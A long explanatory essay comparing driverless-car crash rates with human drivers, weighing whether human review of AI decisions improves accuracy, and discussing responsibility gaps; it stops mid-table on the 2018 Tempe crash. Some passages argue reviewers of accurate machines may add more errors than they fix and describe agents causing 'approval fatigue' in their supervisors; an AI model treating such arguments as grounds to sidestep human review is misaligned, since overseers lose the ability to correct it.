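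Insurance claims are another way to compare driverless cars with human drivers, and they don't depend on anyone's decision to call the police. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than the general driving population. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent against human drivers in recent models with modern safety features, so the fact that Waymo's cars are newer than most explains very little of the gap.

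None of these checks is fully independent. Swiss Re worked with Waymo, and IIHS relied on Waymo for both mileage and crash descriptions. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, so nobody outside Waymo can confirm the mileage used to calculate its crash rates.

The operators' written accounts are probably more reliable about whether a crash happened than about who caused it. Jang had a language model classify the accounts and compared the results with the recorded point of contact. In 26 crashes the damage indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to work out who hit whom, though human readers may be harder to mislead than a language model.

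### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it doesn't think it has driven far enough. The arithmetic bears this out, though only just.

In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once every 45.35 million miles. A driverless fleet that was exactly as deadly would average *m* = *n* ÷ 45.35 fatal crashes over *n* million miles, and its chance of having none would be *e*^(−*m*). By convention, a result is statistically convincing if luck would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. The chance of having no fatal crashes falls to 5 percent when *m* is 3.0, so a fleet would need to drive 3.0 × 45.35, or about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash to show that it was less deadly than human drivers.

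Waymo has driven twice that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a crash at a San Francisco intersection involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed one person. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died. Neither Waymo appears to have been at fault, but both crashes count here because the human figure also includes drivers who did nothing wrong.

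Waymo's cars had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, and human drivers would have had about six. If Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be *e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2), where *m* is the expected number. At 271.3 million miles, *m* is 6.0 and the chance is 6.2 percent. This is encouraging but slightly short of the usual standard of proof, which is 5 percent. With two fatal crashes, the chance falls to 5 percent at about 286 million miles, when *m* is 6.3.

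A third death came in August 2026 in Dallas, where a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him into the side of an empty Waymo, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. This death falls outside both the five areas and the period. If it were included, meeting the same standard would take about 352 million miles, and Waymo's total would also have to include its miles since June and in other cities.

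Six may also be too high an estimate for human drivers. The human figure covers whole urban areas, including fast suburban roads, while almost half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less. The choice of benchmark can change the answer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which would imply only 3.6 deaths over Waymo's distance, and two would then be unremarkable. That rate is a poor match because it includes freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved, but it wouldn't be an outlandish choice.

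Small improvements are much harder to prove. If human drivers would be expected to have *m* fatal crashes over some distance, a fleet that was 20 percent less deadly would have 0.2*m* fewer, while chance typically moves the count by about √*m*. A convincing gap requires 0.2*m* to be at least 1.64 × √*m*, so *m* must be at least 67, which takes about 3 billion miles. Even then, the test would miss the improvement about half the time. A 2016 RAND paper quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* reached the same conclusion. It estimated that fleets would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety."

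Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it took the role of the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because many fatal crashes begin with someone who is drunk or speeding, and software avoids most of the problem by being neither. The second is more interesting, but it comes from the company's own simulator.

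### Whether the average driver is the right comparison

The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues point out that it measures how people drive, not how well they could, and that a machine can beat it without being safe.

The actual average for human drivers, including drunk ones, is clearly the right comparison for deciding whether more driverless cars would reduce a city's injuries, but not for a careful driver deciding whether to give up the wheel. Nobody can properly calculate a crash rate for drivers like her, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. But the driverless car's lead over the average is large enough that it could still be safer than she is. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, a car that does 82 percent better than average would injure about a third as many people as a careful driver. Careful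 drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average to match it, which is harder because other drivers also hit them.

Empty cars complicate the comparison because a car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study's reportable crashes were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between human-driven and driverless cars in how often a severe crash injures someone. Among the more severe crashes, 66 percent of those involving human drivers injured somebody, compared with 28 percent of those involving driverless cars, or 44 percent when the driverless car had people in it.

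Empty cars put fewer people in danger, which has a large effect on injury rates. This can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, though, because airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes. Having fewer people in danger is also a real benefit, as long as empty cars don't add so much traffic that total injuries rise. If all driving had Waymo's present injury rate, total travel could grow more than fivefold before that happened.

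Another objection is that remote workers help the cars. The company replies that an outside auditor has confirmed that its cars are autonomous by industry standards, but this only addresses whether the cars can be called autonomous. The crash record reflects the work of the cars and the remote staff together, so it cannot show how the software would do alone. This hardly matters to a passenger, but it matters to anyone who cites the record as proof that machines need no human help.

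The objection I find hardest to dismiss concerns where the cars drive.

Waymo's figures cover city streets in places with almost no snow. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to compare its cars with human drivers. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that driverless cars are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today."

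### Mistakes that people seldom make

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes, four vehicles got around it. A fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to the hospital.

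This crash would not count in Waymo's comparison even if it had happened on a city street, because nothing touched the Waymo. The company leaves out crashes in which its car wasn't touched because police records of human crashes leave out such vehicles too. The rule is consistent, but it favors Waymo's cars, whose typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place. Understanding AI concludes that nearly all of Waymo's possible mistakes were of this kind. In Arizona, for example, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out of the moving car, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes.

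Other failures involved scenes that most adults understand at a glance:

- **School buses.** Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several had driven past buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The Austin case with the remote worker came a month later.
- **Flooded roads.** In May 2026 the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. It also issued a recall after an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio.
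- **Police and traffic lights.** Austin police reported that the cars ignored officers' hand signals and drove around barricades, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. Waymo blamed the Dallas incident on a light that looked heavily dimmed from the car's lane.

Construction zones caused the most trouble. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Its recall report described more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed the construction signs and he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

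Waymo resumed freeway rides in July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety." The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then suspended its freeway rides in every other market.

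Waymo says the work-zone incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. That doesn't show the risk was low, since a car can drive among road workers a dozen times without harm and kill someone the next time. People drive into work zones too, but three drivers seldom make the same mistake at the same closure, as cars with the same software can. Being able to correct every car at once helps only if the correction works, and the one from the summer evidently didn't work well enough.

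The low injury count on city streets still holds despite these failures, because it already includes any injuries there from a flooded lane or a missed stop arm. But the failures show that cars with a good average record can still have serious weaknesses, and that an average from one kind of road is weak evidence about another. California's response fits the evidence fairly well, because it took the cars off freeways and left them on the streets where they have a long record.

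### One company's record

Cruise, which General Motors owned, is the best reason not to generalize from Waymo's results to all driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco with human ride-hailing. Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise's had significantly more. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise did not fully report the crash to federal regulators, and ended its driverless service that month.

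Both companies had permits for the same city at the same time, and a passenger could not have told which was safer by riding in their cars. The difference was clear only from mileage figures, which most operators don't publish. Amazon's Zoox has reported 18 crashes in California in 2026, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that is good or bad.

Even less is known about Tesla's robotaxis. The company reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none in the following months that Understanding AI reviewed, but it redacts nearly all the important details. Its cars lack lidar, which Waymo and Zoox both use. When Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin in September 2026, federal regulators opened an investigation within a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The investigation concerns whether the vehicle was properly certified,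 not how often it crashes.

Tesla concludes from its published figures that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system in its customers' cars, is about seven times safer than the average driver. But the customer has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figure measures the driver and the system together. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that a credible safety case would have to evaluate the two together, compare them with a clearly defined baseline, and report minor and major collisions separately. Customers also choose when to switch the system on, and may do so mostly where driving is easy.

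Jang's study offers a little evidence about other companies' driverless cars, since its method doesn't need mileage data. With Waymo excluded, these cars struck the vehicle in front about 14 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind, though the sample was so small that the true number could be as high as 45. This suggests that Waymo's cars aren't the only ones that do well in rear-end crashes. The study can't show that the other cars crash less often than people, and Cruise's cars, whose crashes make up much of that sample, crashed at least as often as people.

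American crash reports don't cover the fleets that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run in Chinese cities, so Waymo's record is no evidence of whether those cars are safer than human drivers.

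## Whether a human check makes decisions safer

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 percent of the time, and the person who checks its answers is right 85 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong. Over 2,000 cases, the results would average out like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
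|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 1,615 | 285 |
| Machine wrong | 85 | 15 |

If she has the final say and always follows her own judgment, the pair is right in 1,700 cases, or 85 percent, the same as she would score without the machine. She corrects 85 of its errors but replaces 285 of its right answers with wrong ones, so errors rise from 100 to 300. The two disagree in 370 cases, and the machine is right in 77 percent of those.

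The check improves the results only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose she reconsiders whenever they disagree, and overrules the machine in 60 of the 85 cases where it is wrong and in 30 of the 285 where it is right. The pair then gets 1,930 cases right, or 96.5 percent. If she always knew when to defer to the machine, they would get more than 99 percent right. As a rule of thumb, she should overrule this machine only when she is justifiably more than 95 percent sure of her own answer.

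### What changes the result

A person who is less accurate than the machine can still help if she has information the machine lacks, like the doctor who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions. Suppose she has a decisive fact of this kind in 40 of the 2,000 cases, and the machine gets 20 of those 40 wrong. If she overrules the machine only when such a fact proves it wrong, she corrects 20 errors and introduces none. Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent, however poor her judgment is in the other cases.

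Independence is a generous assumption, though, because whatever misleads the machine may mislead her too. If she were wrong every time the machine was, they would disagree in 200 cases and the machine would be right in all of them. Real errors seem to fall in between. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares how radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of patients with 454 new cancers. The radiologists found 243 and the AI found 271. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 85, but both missed 145. The radiologists still caught 38 that the AI missed, so a second look had some value, although these counts don't show how many false alarms it would have added.

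Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a dangerous disease, the machine classes a patient as healthy, and the doctor disagrees. She has only a 23 percent chance of being right, but if missing the disease is ten times as bad as a needless test, she should order the test. If only one patient in 100 has the disease, the patient is ill in about one in 330 such disagreements, and the test is much harder to justify.

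It may make sense to require a person and the machine to agree before taking an irreversible action. If the machine recommends the action in 5 percent of the cases where it would be a mistake, and the person independently approves 15 percent of those recommendations, the pair acts wrongly in only 0.75 percent of those cases. But the pair also acts in only 81 percent of the cases where it should, compared with 95 percent for the machine alone. A human veto is therefore a good safeguard when doing nothing is fairly harmless, but not when delay also kills.

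### Results from 106 experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, MIT researchers Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone and the two did together. The researchers put 370 results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

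On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). The combination beat both where people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows both patterns. Its AI was 73 percent accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. People judged 55 percent of the reviews correctly by themselves and 69 percent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They classified 81 percent of the birds correctly by themselves and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

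The tasks also included classifying satellite images, predicting house prices and writing code, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. More than 95 percent of the systems gave a person the AI's answer and let them make the final decision, which is roughly what a blanket human-in-the-loop rule requires. On tasks that involved choosing between options, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.27). They may have done better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but that result (0.19) could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference.

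Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Humanwashing* when they infer from these results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Where the AI was better, people who used it still did much better than people without it (0.74), and did worse only than the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI pairs, because a hospital has to choose between a doctor and a machine before it knows which will do better.

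The participants may also have had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that described these experiments. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions that gave people this feedback. With feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it they tended to do worse (−0.17). The gap was larger when people saw explanations: 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

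None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and most of these estimates are compatible with no effect, so the idea is promising but not established. Feedback may also be hard to provide where lives are at stake. People judging hotel reviews can be told the correct answers, but a surgeon who refuses a kidney may never find out how long it lasted in another patient.

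### Doctors, AI and both together

The AI systems in those experiments are old by now, and large language models have since overtaken many doctors on written cases. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 report results for people, AI and the two together. The percentages measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing kidney disease | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
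| Reasoning about written medical cases | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Detecting a brain abnormality in fetal scans | 96.8% | 97% | 98.1% |
| Explaining end-of-life care | 64.6% | 53.3% | 85.4% |

The first row comes from *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026). They gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, and counted how often a doctor's three suggestions included the right diagnosis. One group worked without AI, while the other answered first, then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answers.

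In 178 evaluations, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left the other 93 wrong. Only one of their 69 right answers became wrong after they saw a mistaken suggestion. So the AI helped them a great deal and hardly ever misled them, but they would have done much better by accepting everything it suggested. (The doctors who were about to see the AI's answer also did worse at first than the group without AI, with 25.4 percent right, perhaps because they expected help.)

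Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. They built a version of the older GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's, pointed out where they disagreed and commented on both. In a randomized trial with 70 American doctors, those who answered before consulting it scored 82 percent and those who saw its analysis first scored 85 percent. Doctors using only ordinary references scored 75 percent. The AI alone scored 87 percent in the paper's detailed results and 90 percent in its summary, but the trial was too small to show a clear difference between the AI alone and doctors working with it.

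That was still an improvement on an earlier trial of 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, Cohen reports a better result from a later trial on treatment decisions. Doctors who used a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, which did better than doctors who had only the internet and medical references.

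Written cases are easier for the AI because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. A study at a Boston hospital instead used the real records of 76 emergency patients. According to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*, OpenAI's o1 model gave the right diagnosis in 67 percent of cases on the first information available, compared with 50 to 55 percent for doctors. With more information the gap narrowed, to 82 percent for the model and 70 to 79 percent for doctors. The model worked only from text, as KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) points out, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient. This extra information could make the doctor useful as a check, although the study doesn't measure how useful.

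The pair did best in the last two rows of the table. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, a formula made the final decision by giving equal weight to the AI's estimate and a senior doctor's confidence. The doctor contributed information but couldn't overrule the AI, and the gain was only about one case in 100. The larger gain came in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, where 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for their medical validity. They gave a score of 4 or more to 85.4 percent of the explanations that doctors had written by revising an AI draft. This was a writing task, so a doctor could fix the bad sentences in a draft and keep the good ones, whereas overruling a diagnosis means rejecting all of it.

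Another way to use differing errors is to ask several people and several machines. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that such mixed groups were the most reliable, again on written cases, because people often got right what the AIs got wrong, and vice versa. Clinical research on ordinary pairs is less encouraging. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 studies, found that AI can help clinicians, but that the two together rarely achieve everything their combined strengths would allow.

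### Letting each decide different cases

In a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model was more accurate than 78 percent of them by one measure, yet giving them its results did not improve their accuracy on average. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team ran the study, blames "automation neglect," meaning that the radiologists gave the AI less weight than it deserved, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. (The measure of accuracy was agreement with five expert radiologists, as *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) explains, so anyone who correctly disagreed with the experts would have lost marks.)

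The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and it did harm when it was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that doctors read the rest, using the AI only when they are unsure. The Arbitrator would do something similar with kidneys.

A Spanish trial tested a similar division on mammograms from 31,301 women. The AI cleared the two-thirds of exams that it classed as low risk, and radiologists read only the remaining third. Even with less human reading, this approach found 15 percent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, but it also recalled nearly 15 percent more women for further tests, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial applied both methods to every exam, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*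 from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software. The two radiologists could therefore catch cancers that the AI had dismissed.

Larger studies of breast screening have also favored AI, but they tested a different question, whether radiologists do better with AI than without it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that, among 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those who did not found 5.7. The radiologists chose when to use AI, which may have affected the comparison. The randomized MASAI trial avoided that problem and found that using AI detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading, without increasing false alarms (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

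These results show that adding AI to a radiologist helps. Neither comparison included the AI working alone, so they can't show whether the radiologist improves on the AI. Supporters of human review often cite successful partnerships of this kind, but a rule that requires a human check needs evidence that adding a human works better than using the AI alone.

### Why people miss the machine's mistakes

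Doctors in several of these trials trusted the AI too little, but people who supervise a machine for a long time are more likely to trust it too much, because it is nearly always right. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their GPS into rivers, and students in a simulated emergency who followed a robot away from the fire exits.

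Automation bias can look negligible in a trial because the AI makes few mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. A pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it in only 0.6 percent of the readings. But the AI alone was wrong in only 2.3 percent of cases, so the pathologists may have accepted up to a quarter of its errors.

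Watching the road doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In an experiment that Trent Victor and his colleagues at Volvo reported in 2018, drivers spent half an hour on a test track getting used to a partly automated car. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a bag in the road. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. They evidently expected the car to deal with the obstacle and realized too late that it would not.

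Even a driver who knows she must act needs time. Bo Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take over from an automated car, and longer if they had been holding a phone. At 65 mph, a car travels more than 250 feet in that time. The car in Santa Monica had far less room. Waymo estimates that even an attentive driver would barely have slowed before hitting the girl, so someone who first had to take over from the machine would probably not have braked at all.

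The more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in during an emergency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little help. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue." It also produces more material than anyone could check in the time available. The Waymo cars that stalled during the San Francisco power cut similarly overwhelmed their remote staff.

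A more accurate machine makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer checks 50 cases a day. She will see an error about once every 20 working days. If she wrongly overrules just 1 percent of the machine's correct answers, she will introduce about ten errors for every one she could correct. On these numbers, her safest policy is to approve everything, which leaves little reason to have a reviewer.

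### Ben Green's objection

Lawmakers often require human reviewers without evidence that they can do the job. The technology scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that such requirements can do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson et al.).

For example, an agency might buy a program that predicts which families will neglect their children. When critics object that the program is inaccurate, the agency replies that a social worker makes every final decision. This makes the objection less persuasive, even though nobody has tested whether the social worker can recognize the program's mistakes. If a child comes to harm, the agency can also blame the social worker's decision rather than its own choice of program.

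In Michigan's fraud program, many of the findings that people reviewed were still wrong, yet a rule that simply required human review would have allowed all of them. Some American disclosure bills would also reward a token review. Wilson and colleagues call the practice of mentioning a human to make a system sound safe "humanwashing," by analogy with greenwashing.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that general-purpose AI makes the problem worse. Each match from a face-matching program is either right or wrong, so the police can measure its error rate and tell officers how far to trust it. A language model's summary of a case can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. To notice the omission, an officer would have to reread the whole file, which the summary was meant to spare her. The summary is also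 fluent and sounds well argued, whether or not it is right.

Green's objection is convincing as a criticism of using human review in place of testing, but it doesn't follow that agencies should remove the reviewers. Michigan's findings were wrong even more often when nobody reviewed them, and a government determined to use a bad program may well use it with or without human review. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. That seems right, and it would help identify both bad programs and useless reviewers.

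### What a useful check needs

Defenders of oversight can reply that most of these failures involve people who were not properly prepared for the job. Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. They learn how each mode of the autopilot works and how it can fail, and airlines encourage them to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills, according to The Straits Times. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures for people who supervise AI agents, including training to recognize fatigue, rotating staff, and pauses that make them think before they approve something. To keep screeners' attention from fading, airport security adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often, and their managers can measure how many they miss.

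Training may also help people accept good advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-income country in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4 percent with a language model, compared with 42.6 percent for those without the model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the course, but the gain was larger than in their own trial.

It is less clear whether a reviewer should form her own opinion before she sees the machine's. Doing so keeps her judgment independent, which is what makes a second opinion valuable. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, probably because the AI was more accurate than they were and its influence helped them. Independence is worth protecting when the reviewer is about as good as the machine or has different information.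 Otherwise it may preserve her mistakes. The researchers also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis leaned toward whatever the doctor had already written.

A human check on individual cases is therefore most likely to help when the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on the cases she decides, or has relevant information that the machine lacks. She also needs enough time and the authority to change the result. If acting wrongly would be far worse than failing to act when needed, a veto can be worthwhile even if the reviewer is less accurate than the machine.

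A surgeon who inspects a donated kidney meets these conditions because she can see damage that the national data may not show. But hospitals' refusals suggest that surgeons don't always use their discretion well. Nobody meets the conditions when a child runs in front of a car. A remote worker who advises a stationary car has more time, but the one in Austin had the authority to advise the car and still gave the wrong answer. The company would therefore need to know how often its remote workers' answers are right.

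An organization can measure whether a human check makes decisions safer. It can record the machine's original answer and every change a reviewer makes, then count how many changes were improvements. For cases where the right answer never becomes known, it can mix in test cases with known answers. If the reviewers make more answers worse than better, the organization can retrain them, give them fewer and harder cases, or stop having them review decisions.

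People can also check the machine's overall results without judging any particular patient's case. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past exams from Britain's National Health Service, and it found 54.1 percent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. When they ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset its threshold for flagging an exam, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A radiologist looking at one mammogram at a time would have been unlikely to notice this difference.

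## Who answers for a machine's decision

A human reviewer may still be useful even if she doesn't make decisions safer, because she can answer for them. Bearing responsibility is one of the nine jobs that Crootof and colleagues list for a human in the loop. If a machine decides alone and someone dies, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and some consider it a reason not to let machines make certain decisions, however well they perform.

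### The responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. This is easy to apply to ordinary products. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

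Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child and injures him. The parents never told it to gallop. The manufacturer didn't program it to, and could not have predicted it, because the robot learned the habit in the family's apartment. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either of them. Society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they do.

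Robert Sparrow turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and the more it learns for itself, the less they control it. The commanding officer accepted some risk by sending it, much as he would by firing artillery that might land off target. But if the aircraft really chose its own target, he would be punished for a choice he did not make. Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be punished either, because punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that could move other people to pity, and no foreseeable machine can suffer like that.

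Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to answer for what they do. His conclusion also depends on the premise that nobody may fight a war in a way that typically leaves no one responsible for the deaths. He thinks we owe this to our enemies as a minimum of respect, a view close to the dignity argument. He thinks we also owe it to the relatives of the dead, who are entitled to know who killed them and why. He and Howard later argued that people should give up driving, which suggests that he doesn't think a responsibility gap rules out driverless cars.

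### Whether a car or an organ formula leaves a gap

A responsibility gap exists only if the maker could not foresee what the machine did, the user did not control it, and the machine itself cannot be blamed. A passenger in a Waymo has about as much control as a passenger on a bus, and it makes no sense to blame the car. So whether there is a gap depends on whether the maker could have foreseen what the car did.

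Engineers can predict that children will run into the road near schools, even though they could not have predicted that a car would meet a particular girl in Santa Monica on a particular morning. Waymo decides how its cars should drive near schools, and it can test in a simulator what its software has learned before putting it on the road. After the recall in June 2026, Waymo could hardly claim that it could not foresee its cars entering closed work zones in November.

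Matthias would reply that this kind of knowledge isn't enough. He argues that a manufacturer that knows 97 percent of its elevators work almost perfectly still has no guarantee against a particular error. This seems too strict. A drug company that knows its product will kill one patient in 10,000 cannot say which one, but it is still responsible for deciding to sell the drug, and we can ask whether that decision was reasonable. However, being responsible for a risk is not quite the same as being responsible for a particular death, and the difference may matter to the patient's family.

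Some crashes would still happen that no reasonable amount of testing could have prevented. Human drivers have blameless crashes too, and Matthias accepts that society sometimes bears the loss from an accident that was nobody's fault. Driverless cars might reduce the number of deaths but increase the share for which nobody is to blame. To prefer human drivers for that reason, someone would have to value being able to blame a person more than preventing the additional deaths.

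The US kidney formula doesn't leave a gap of this kind. Matthias himself says that people who write a program line by line are responsible for its errors, because anyone can inspect and correct the instructions. The race adjustment that delayed Black patients was a multiplication that anyone could look up. Britain's liver score is a harder case, since nobody intended cancer to lower a patient's priority. But whoever approved the score could have compared its predictions for patients with and without cancer, as specialists later did.

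Too many people are partly responsible for an organ formula's results. For the 2026 lung rules, they include the federal agency that ordered the change, the board that adopted it and the hospitals that list patients. If a very sick patient dies after losing her place, each can blame another, and her family will probably never be able to show that she would have lived under the formula's old weights.

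### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented test of these ideas is the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a test vehicle was approaching at about 44 mph under computer control, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system detected:

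| Seconds before impact | Classified her as | Prediction or action |
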